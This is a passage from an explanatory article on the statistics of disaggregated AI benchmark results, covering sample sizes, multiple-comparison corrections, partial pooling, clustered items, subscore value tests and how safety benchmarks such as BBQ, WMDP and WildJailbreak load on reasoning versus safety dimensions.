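Evaluators can estimate how much true scores vary across subsets by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed scores. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. For 20 subsets that all have a true score of 80% and a standard error of 5.66 points, both quantities will be about 32, so the estimated spread will be close to zero.

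Lum and colleagues also warn against using the usual bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data at hand, to put an interval around the spread. The new samples contain the original noise plus the noise of redrawing. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences between the groups, these intervals never included the true spread of zero in 1,000 runs, while a version that subtracted both kinds of noise included it in 99.7% of them. On real data, a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year seemed clearly better at recognising high earners in some racial and age groups than in others, but after the correction the researchers could not rule out that it did equally well in all of them.

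### How many items a comparison takes

A gap between two subsets counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Because measured gaps vary around the true one, a true gap of exactly that size would pass only half of the time. For an 80% chance of detection (80% power), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. With n items in each subset and true accuracies p₁ and p₂, this gives

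n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell 80% from 70%, the evaluators need 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 items in each subset. Other gaps need these numbers:

| True accuracies | Items needed in each subset |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 |

With 50 items in each subset, the chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 70% is only 21%. The measured gap has to exceed about 17 points to be significant, so any significant result will greatly exaggerate the true gap of 10 points.

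Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. In the *BMJ* in 2015, Burke and colleagues used Bayes's rule to calculate how likely a positive finding in a subgroup of patients is to be true. The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. Suppose an evaluator compares 100 pairs of subsets with 50 items in each. In ten pairs the true scores are 80% and 70%, and in the other 90 there is no true difference. About two of the ten real differences will be significant, but so will four or five of the other 90 pairs at the 5% level. About a third of the significant gaps would therefore be real. With 290 items per subset, nearly two thirds would be.

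Comparing two models on one subset takes fewer questions, because both models answer the same ones and tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller therefore advises evaluators to calculate the standard error of the differences between the models' scores on each question. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Detecting differences of that size within every subset would take about that many questions in each.

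### Many comparisons at once

A table of scores on 20 subsets contains 190 pairs to compare. If all the subsets are equally hard and the evaluator tests each pair at the 5% level, an average of 9.5 pairs will show a significant difference by chance. About nine in ten such tables will have at least one such pair.

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they want to know which patients benefit most from a treatment. A well-known example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 804 of the patients who received aspirin had died, compared with 1,016 of those who did not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, describes how the researchers then divided the patients into 12 groups by astrological sign. Aspirin seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns but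 to do nothing for patients born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died with aspirin and 147 without. Doctors would not act on these differences, but Peto argues that they often believe other subgroup results with no better statistical support.

*The challenge of subgroup analyses* (Lagakos, 2006), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, discusses the problem. *Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* (Wang, Lagakos and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 97 trials from one year of the same journal. Wang and colleagues note that ten independent tests at the 5% level have a more than 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Of the 59 trials that reported subgroups, 40 left it unclear whether any of these analyses had been planned in advance. Fifteen claimed that the treatment worked differently in some subgroup, and only two of those mentioned the risk from multiple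 tests. Wang and colleagues add that planning many analyses in advance does not remove that risk.

They also describe a common mistake that evaluators of AI systems can easily repeat. Suppose model B beats model A significantly on English items but not on Portuguese ones. This does not establish that B's advantage depends on the language, because the Portuguese subset may be too small to show a significant difference. The evaluator has to test whether the two advantages differ, which statisticians call a test for interaction. Only 16 of the 59 trials reported such tests for all their subgroups.

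The simplest protection against chance findings is to count the tests. A trial of calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women had 60 planned subgroup analyses, and its researchers noted that up to three could be significant by chance alone. A stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. *The Influence of Lunar Phases on Complications in Cataract Surgery* sorted 16,965 patients into 24 groups, by zodiac sign and by whether the moon was waxing or waning. Several differences between the highest and lowest complication rates were significant at the 5% level. But 24 groups make 276 pairs, so the corrected level was 0.05 / 276 = 0.00018, and no difference met it.

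Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, which EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons* calls the family-wise error rate. With many subsets this is so strict that it misses most real differences. Evaluators who are looking for weaknesses to investigate may prefer to control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among the findings), as Xu and Wu did. The standard method, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, works as follows:

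1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m comparisons, meaning the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and compare the one at rank i with the limit 0.05 × i / m.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and report that comparison and all those ranked before it.

In this invented example, an evaluator has compared each of ten subsets with the rest of the benchmark:

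| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.19 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

The evaluator would report five subsets without a correction but only one with Bonferroni. Comparing each subset with the rest also requires fewer tests, since 20 subsets need only 20 tests, while comparing every pair would take 190.

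Some AI evaluations already work this way. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) flags a model's result on a small group of questions as unusual only if it is still far from the expected score after this correction. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main tests together and labels the rest, including analyses of single benchmarks, as exploratory. The correction works only if it covers every comparison the evaluator made. The software library *evalci* (2026) therefore runs all pairwise comparisons between models and corrects for all of them, whichever ones the user later publishes.

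### Partial pooling

Peto's advice for most subgroups is to rely mainly on the overall result and give little weight to the subgroup's own. Partial pooling applies this idea in proportion to how noisy each subset is. An evaluator has two pieces of information about a subset's true accuracy. One is its measured score, with standard error s. The other is the mean of all subsets, from which the true accuracies typically differ by t. The best combination weights each piece by its precision, which is one divided by its variance, so the subset's own score gets the weight

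w = (1/s²) / (1/s² + 1/t²) = t² / (t² + s²)

and the pooled estimate is

mean + w × (score − mean)

Suppose a subset of 50 items scores 60% when the mean is 80%, and the true spread between subsets is t = 5 points. The standard error, calculated at the mean, is s = 5.66 points. The weight is 25 / (25 + 32) = 0.44, and the estimate is 80 − 0.44 × 20, or about 71%. With other subset sizes, the same score of 60% gives these estimates:

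| Items in the subset | Weight of its own score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 77% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 71% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 61% |

The spread t can be estimated from the data, for example with Lum and colleagues' formula. If 20 subset scores have a variance of 57 and an average squared standard error of 32, t² is 57 − 32 = 25, so t is 5. With only a handful of subsets, this estimate is very uncertain.

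Pooling introduces a bias because it pulls every score towards the mean, including scores that are correct. But it usually removes enough noise to make the estimates closer to the truth on average. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods* (2026) reports that in simulated clinical trials such methods have a substantially lower mean squared error than separate estimates for each subgroup, and that regulators' guidance now covers them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models. For narrow topics with few observations, it uses evidence from other topics in the same field, but not from other fields.

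Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, pool data more selectively. Their test data on 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients. A regression estimates each group's result from its attributes, with an extra term for their combination and a penalty that keeps this term small unless the data support it. The six women's result therefore moves towards the result expected from their age, gender and ethnicity, rather than towards the average of all patients. On two public datasets, this method was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups.

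Pooling can hide a real failure in a small group. Suppose a system gets only three of ten items right in some language, while the mean is 80% and t is 5 points. The pooled estimate is 73%, which looks like a mild weakness. But a system with a true accuracy of 80% would score three or lower less than once in a thousand times. The estimate is wrong because the formula assumes that true accuracies follow a bell curve with a spread of 5 points, which makes a true accuracy of 30% practically impossible. This assumption is most doubtful for the groups that pooling affects most, because a group with few test items often has little training data too and may therefore be an outlier.

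Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and by testing whether any subset lies too far from the others for the assumption to hold. They can also pool only subsets that they expect to be similar. Pooled estimates are better for ranking subsets or predicting future scores, because they stop the smallest subsets from taking the highest and lowest ranks by chance. The raw score and its interval are safer when searching for severe failures, because missing a problem is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

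### Related items

The standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text. If the system misreads the text, it may get all of them wrong, so five such questions carry less information than five unrelated ones. With m items in each cluster and a correlation r between scores in the same cluster, the effective number of items is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

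If results on questions about the same document have a correlation of r = 0.5, 50 questions about ten documents give about as much information as 17 independent questions, and the confidence interval widens from ±11 to about ±19 points. For the same reason, 50 questions tried ten times each give less information than 500 different questions.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on three benchmarks with Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but a formula that accounts for questions sharing a passage gave 1.34, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

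The effect of clustering on a breakdown depends on how the subsets divide the clusters. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. For the total score, the ten versions of a question form a cluster, and Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88. Within one language, every question occurs only once, so this clustering does not arise. Evaluators can also measure the gap between two languages more precisely by comparing results on the same questions. With scores of about 80%, the interval for the gap is ±7 points if the questions are unrelated and about ±5 if results on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5. A breakdown by topic puts all versions of a question in the same subset, so clustering still affects the uncertainty of each topic's score.

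### This benchmark or similar items

An interval also depends on which of NIST's two readings of a score the evaluator means: accuracy on the fixed benchmark, or accuracy on similar questions in general (generalised accuracy). NIST's full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), explains why the two need different intervals. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model's answers to the same items vary, while generalised accuracy is also uncertain because the benchmark could have included easier or harder questions.

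Suppose a subset of 50 items has a score of 80%, so the variance per item is 0.16. In this invented case, 0.10 of it comes from differences between items and 0.06 from randomness in the answers:

| Tries per item | Interval for these 50 items | Interval for similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.8 points | ±11.1 points |
| 10 | ±2.1 points | ±9.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±8.8 points |

The ordinary formula gives the ±11.1 points in the first row, so it is right for similar items but too wide for the fixed 50. NIST found the same pattern with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. An evaluator who wants to know which model did better on the fixed 50 can use the narrow interval, but the railway company needs the wide one because it wants to know how the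 models would do on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider generalised linear mixed models, which have long been common in other fields. In its simplest form, such a model describes the probability p of a correct answer as

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

and treats the difficulties as a random sample from a larger population. The team analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks this way. The estimated accuracies were similar to plain averages, but the intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower. The price is additional assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check against the data.

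The analysis also found that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the tested models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models tended to get the same table questions right or wrong every time, but their answers to a single argument question varied more, so repeated tries would narrow the interval more for the arguments.

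The larger population can also include new subjects. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) notes that MMLU's questions belong to subjects, which in turn belong to broader fields. If a reader wants to know how a model would do on a subject outside the benchmark, the differences between subjects add uncertainty that more questions on the existing subjects would not reduce. No interval accounts for the possibility that the questions are unrepresentative. Miller's formulas assume a random draw from all possible questions, but people usually write benchmark questions or pick whatever is available.

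### Subsets too small to score

Suppose the railway's benchmark has only 12 questions about step-free access, of which the assistant gets nine right (an invented case). The score is 75%, with a Wilson interval from 47% to 91%. The evaluators have four options:

| Option | Result for the 12 questions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more items | About 70 items for ±10 points, 290 for ±5 | Cost, and good items may be hard to find |
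| Merge with a similar subset | With 40 questions about booking assistance, 36 of them right, the joint score is 87% | Hides the difference between the two topics |
| Publish a wide interval | 75% (47% to 91%) | Readers may remember only the 75% |
| State that no conclusion is possible | "12 items, too few to judge" | The group disappears from the results |

Collecting more items is the best choice if a failure would do serious harm. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* recommends a test set roughly balanced across groups for any evaluation meant to be conclusive, which means deliberately collecting more items for the rarer groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that stops testing separately for each group of results once its estimate is precise enough, so evaluators can spend the rest of their budget on groups that are still uncertain. Researchers sometimes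 generate synthetic items for rare groups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), scores from synthetic data were closer to the reference results for combined groups than scores from the real test data were, though synthetic items may not be realistic.

Merging small groups makes sense if evaluators have a reason to expect similar results from them and decide to merge them before seeing the scores. Herlihy and colleagues criticise the habit of combining small groups under "other", because those groups may have only their small size in common.

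The last option is often applied as a minimum size. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* leaves cells with fewer than 100 cases blank, and many cells end up blank. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups can further marginalise already disadvantaged people. A minimum size also excludes small samples that could reveal a bad failure, even though they cannot establish good performance. If the company requires 80% accuracy on access questions, nine out of 12 is inconclusive, and even a perfect score would be, because its interval starts at 76%. But two out of 12 would have an interval from 5% to 45%, which is enough to conclude that the assistant falls short. It is therefore better to compare the interval with the required accuracy than to apply a fixed minimum, and to write that nothing can be concluded only when the interval includes values on both sides of the requirement.

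## When a subset score tells more than the total

A subset score can be precise and still be redundant. If every model that does well overall does equally well on Portuguese questions, a company comparing models learns little from the Portuguese scores beyond what the totals show. A breakdown is worth the effort only if some subset scores differ from what readers would expect from the total, or if a difference would be harmful enough that someone has to check for it.

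### The argument for breakdowns

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, set out a general case for breakdowns. Its steps are:

1. People who use or regulate AI systems have to decide about particular situations, for instance whether a system is safe enough for medical diagnosis.
2. A system performs better in some situations than in others.
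3. An aggregate score does not reveal these differences.
4. Evaluators should therefore break results down by the features that affect performance, instead of or alongside the aggregate score.

Besides the face-analysis results from Gender Shades, the article gives several examples of uneven performance. On a test of spatial reasoning, systems did much worse on problems about the concept of a boundary than on problems about top and bottom. An AI system for breast cancer screening was better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. The article also cites BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, as an example of an aggregate that is hard to interpret. Its leaderboard combines all the tasks, so one about sports counts as much as one about causal reasoning.

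Burnell and colleagues also ask evaluators to publish item-level data and to label each item with its features. Analyses of single items have shown that one image classifier recognised ships and horses by the background or by watermarks naming the picture's source. Their article cites a finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full.

### Objections to each step

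Many decisions cover a wide range of situations. A developer testing a new training method wants to know whether it helps in general, and a company choosing one chatbot for all its staff cannot list everything they will ask. For situations that no subset covers, the total may be the best available estimate of performance. The argument for relying on subset scores is therefore strongest when a system has a known and risky use.

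Uneven performance does not always distinguish one model from another. Suppose a railway company is comparing assistants, and every one scores about 30 points lower in Portuguese than in English (an invented case). The gap matters for deciding whether to offer the service in Portuguese at all, but not for choosing between the assistants.

Readers who know how other models scored can also estimate some of what an aggregate score leaves out. If models usually score 30 points lower in Portuguese than in English and a quarter of the items are in Portuguese, an assistant with a total of 82% probably scores about 89.5% in English and 59.5% in Portuguese. The railway's assistant actually scored 90% and 58%.

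The remaining objections are that labelling items takes labour, choosing the features takes expertise, breakdowns need space, and small subsets can produce false findings. Burnell and colleagues concede most of these, and suggest putting the details online, using many varied items, choosing features in advance and correcting for multiple comparisons. Language models can now write many of the labels, as they do in EvalTree, so labelling probably takes less work than it did in 2023, though more labels also mean more chance findings. Burnell and colleagues conclude that evaluators must weigh the resources a breakdown requires against the possible consequences of a failure, and that no single solution suits every case.

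### One number for many benchmarks

If subset scores rise and fall together across models, readers can estimate each one from the total, as in the railway example, and most of what a breakdown adds is noise. Scores on whole benchmarks do largely move together.

The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this in its Capabilities Index, which condenses results from many benchmarks into one value per model and converts that value back into an expected score on each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying formula:

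expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The researchers estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4o's at 1.77. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope (α) of 2, the expected scores would be 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o.

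Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 71% of the variance between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted the formula to the same scores. The formula's errors on some benchmarks were informative. Claude models did better than it predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

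Other analyses also find a dominant common factor. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between models. The first component captured about half of the variance, and all the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights. The second was only borderline significant. It favoured models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and its five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

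Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the six statistical descriptions of the results they compared, they preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose strongly with model size. The factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction-following, did not grow with size once they accounted for other influences, and depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Several kinds of tuning that helped with IFEval were associated with lower results on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. A total can therefore rise with model size even when the factor specific to instruction-following does not.

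Researchers disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 study found a single general factor, while another, by Burnell and colleagues, found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

The cause of the correlation also matters. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves performance on every task, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but if the contingent explanation is right, the total is a poor guide to any ability a particular developer has neglected. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

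### Benchmarks as tools for ranking

A defender of headline scores can also argue that benchmarks exist mainly to rank models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt holds a version of this view, although he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, whereas accuracies do not, even between similar datasets. For example, when researchers retrained the main image classifiers of the 2010s on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that resembles the ImageNet benchmark only in size, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

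By this reasoning, 58% would be an unreliable forecast of the railway assistant's accuracy on other Portuguese questions, but a ranking of several assistants might well stay the same on those questions. A ranking is enough for a company that has already decided to use an assistant and only has to pick one, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to advise passengers on refunds, which is the kind of decision Burnell and colleagues have in mind.

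Hardt also warns that the stability of rankings does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, as most tests of language models do. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. A candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins. In an invented example, model A beats model B on two of three tasks, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weak models then join the leaderboard, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank falls to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Zhang and Hardt conclude that the more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the more sensitive its rankings are to irrelevant changes.

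### A test from educational measurement

Schools and licensing boards have also had to decide, for decades, whether to report subscores, which are scores on parts of a test. Examinees want to know their strengths and weaknesses as well as their total. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposed guidelines for when to report a subscore, based on how accurately different scores predict an examinee's true subscore, which is the score they would get on an unlimited supply of similar items.

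The test depends on reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences between examinees and not from chance. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive it as follows:

1. Without any information about an examinee, the best guess at the true subscore is the average of all examinees. This guess has a certain mean squared error.
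2. A prediction based on a measured score reduces that error by a share equal to the squared correlation between the measured score and the true subscore.
3. For the measured subscore, this squared correlation is its reliability.
4. The measured total is related to the true subscore only through the true total. Its squared correlation with the true subscore is therefore the squared correlation between the true subscore and the true total, multiplied by the reliability of the total.

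A subscore adds value if

reliability of the subscore > (correlation of true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

To apply this to AI, evaluators can treat models as the examinees. Suppose that many models have taken a benchmark of 400 items, and that their true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, both overall and on a subset of 50 items (an invented case). True differences then have a variance of 10² = 100. Chance adds a variance of about 42 to a score on 50 items and about 5 to a score on all 400, by the standard error formula. The subset score has a reliability of 100 / 142 = 0.70, and the total has one of 100 / 105 = 0.95. The result now depends on the correlation:

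| Correlation of true subset score and true total | Error removed by the total | Error removed by the subset score | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.70 | Total |
| 0.86 | 0.86² × 0.95 = 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| 0.70 | 0.70² × 0.95 = 0.47 | 0.70 | Subset score |

With a correlation of 0.95, the total score estimates a model's ability on the subset better than the model's answers to those 50 items do. The subset would need about 130 items for its own score to be the better estimate.

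Sinharay and colleagues apply the test to an exam for future primary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Error removed by the subscore | Error removed by the total | Error removed by a weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

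Only the mathematics subscore predicts its true score better than the total does. The last column gives a weighted average of the subscore and the examinee's total, which is a form of partial pooling. Mary, a fictional examinee, answered 12 of 30 mathematics questions correctly, compared with an average of 19.4, but her total was nearly average. Her estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the weighted average. Weighted averages predict better than either score alone in all four subjects, but test-takers may not like the idea that their mathematics result depends partly on their reading.

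Acting on unreliable subscores leads to many wrong decisions. In one study, researchers split a teachers' exam into three short forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On the first form, 373 examinees scored low in mathematics (5) and high in science (7). Only 49% of them scored higher in science than in mathematics on the second form. In a survey of 25 real tests, 16 had no subscore worth reporting. Simulations suggested that, to be worth reporting, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correction for measurement error.

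Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut. They estimate the ratio of the two sides of Haberman's test as

1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂

where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for measurement error. A result above 1 means that the subscore adds value. One section of a training exam for doctors had a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82, which gives 0.9, so the examiners would do better to report only the total.

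Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number explained 71% to 81% of the variance on AI benchmarks with enough data. As a rough comparison, in the invented population of models above, a 200-item benchmark would have a reliability of about 0.9 and pass the test, while a 20-item benchmark would have a reliability of about 0.5 and fail. Most whole benchmarks are therefore probably worth scoring separately. Subsets within a benchmark are smaller and likely to follow the total more closely, so fewer of them will pass.

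### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

Haberman's test takes the subsets as given, but a subset may itself mix several abilities. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* is a method for finding such mixtures, which the research institute Ai2 published in September 2026. It uses multidimensional item response theory. Item response theory, which also comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and how well the question separates strong from weak test-takers. The multidimensional version allows for more than one ability. In its usual form, with two abilities, the probability of a correct answer is

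σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b is the question's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. Suppose a question in a safety benchmark has a₁ = 0.2 for safety, a₂ = 1.5 for reasoning and b = 0 (invented numbers). A model with high safety (2) and weak reasoning (−1) answers correctly with a probability of 25%, and a model with low safety (−1) and good reasoning (1) with a probability of 79%. The question would reward the less safe model.

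Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on general reasoning and ten from its own safety suite. The method had no information about which benchmarks were meant to measure what. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis. Many benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but some did not:

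| Questions | What they test | Dimension that scores mainly follow |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | General reasoning |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | General reasoning, in reverse |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | Resistance to tricks that elicit harmful answers | Safety |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | Willingness to answer innocent requests | General reasoning |
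| HarmBench, standard and contextual requests | Refusal to help with harmful acts | Safety |
| HarmBench, copyright requests | Refusal to reproduce protected text | Much less aligned with safety |

A BBQ question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber tests for age bias, but a model also has to keep track of who did what, so a low BBQ score may be partly due to poor reasoning. On WMDP, models that reasoned better scored lower, because WMDP counts a model's failure to supply dangerous knowledge as a success. If a developer improved a model's reasoning without changing how it handles harmful requests, its BBQ score could rise and its WMDP score fall, and the average of the two might not change.

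These results suggest reporting separate scores for WildJailbreak's harmful and harmless prompts, because the two sets track different abilities and their average is hard to interpret. A BBQ score adds less to a report that already includes a good measure of reasoning. Ai2 concludes only that one score can combine several signals, not that the benchmarks are flawed.

The two dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, though. A split between safety and reasoning is not surprising with ten safety and six reasoning benchmarks, and a suite with more coding or vision tasks might produce further dimensions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks target various kinds of harm instead of one shared ability. On that view, a good score for refusing to write phishing emails poorly predicts a model's answers about self-harm.

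### Where the subscore test fits AI badly

The test assumes that the reader already has other models' results. To predict Mary's mathematics score from her total, Sinharay and colleagues needed to know the average mathematics score and how mathematics scores relate to totals. They got both from thousands of other examinees. Epoch AI can likewise convert its index into expected scores only because it has separate scores for many models on each benchmark, some from its own tests and some from other sources. A user with only one model's total can't make the prediction, so someone has to produce breakdowns for many models before anyone can show that breakdowns are unnecessary.

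Evaluations also have few examinees. Thousands of people took the teachers' exam, but an evaluation report may compare only 15 models. With 15 models, an estimated correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.95. If the total has a reliability of 0.95, the share of error it removes could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.86, so a subset with a reliability of 0.70 might pass or fail. Sinharay (2019) describes statistical tests for whether a subscore's advantage is larger than chance would produce. Adding more models helps less than expected because, as Hardy and colleagues point out, many of the leaderboard's entries are modified versions of a small number of base models.

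The choice of models can also inflate the correlation. In this invented example, three old models and three new ones take tests of coding and medicine:

| Model | Coding | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Old 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Old 3 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| New 1 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| New 2 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| New 3 | 90% | 80% | 85% |

Within each generation, the better a model is at coding, the worse it is at medicine. The average still seems to predict both, because the correlation between coding and medicine scores across all six models is 0.96. A hospital choosing among the three new models would need the separate scores, because the averages are identical.

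Real data have a similar problem. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores tend to correlate more highly when the models span many years, because models released far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance between 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. When Krakauer analysed shorter periods separately, using four benchmarks, the share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length. With so few models in the later period, the decline is only suggestive. Saturated benchmarks may also have contributed, since scores near 100% leave little variance to share.

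Hardy and colleagues found that the published leaderboard is least dependable at the top. They ranked the models again by the general factor, estimated in a way that filters out noise. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the published one, but only one of the models in the published top 1% stayed there, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%. They conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise, while the broader order is fairly stable. A ranking by average score is therefore a weak guide for choosing among the best models, as buyers often want to do.

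Comparing only similar models does not solve the problem, because it also lowers reliability. If the standard deviation of the true accuracies in the earlier example were 3 points instead of 10, the reliability of the 50-item subset would fall from 0.70 to 0.18, and that of the total from 0.95 to 0.63. The subset score would then add value only if its correlation with the total were below 0.53. A subset that fails this test may still reflect a real difference in ability, but evaluators would need more items to measure it.

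The test is least suitable for rare and dangerous failures. It compares mean squared errors across all models, so it gives no extra weight to mistakes that harm people. Suppose two chatbots with the same total score each answer 1,000 questions about medicine doses. The first gives dangerous advice once and the second ten times, so they score 99.9% and 99.0%. A prediction of 99.5% for both, based on the total, would be off by at most half a point. That gives a very small mean squared error, even though the second chatbot gives dangerous advice ten times as often.

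*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports substantial ceiling effects on safety benchmarks, meaning that many models score close to the maximum. If models hardly differ, a subset score has a reliability close to zero and fails the test, however precisely evaluators have measured it. But evaluators often use a safety score to establish that a model meets a standard, not that it differs from other models. A hospital would want to know that a chatbot gave no dangerous advice in 1,000 answers even if every competitor did equally well.

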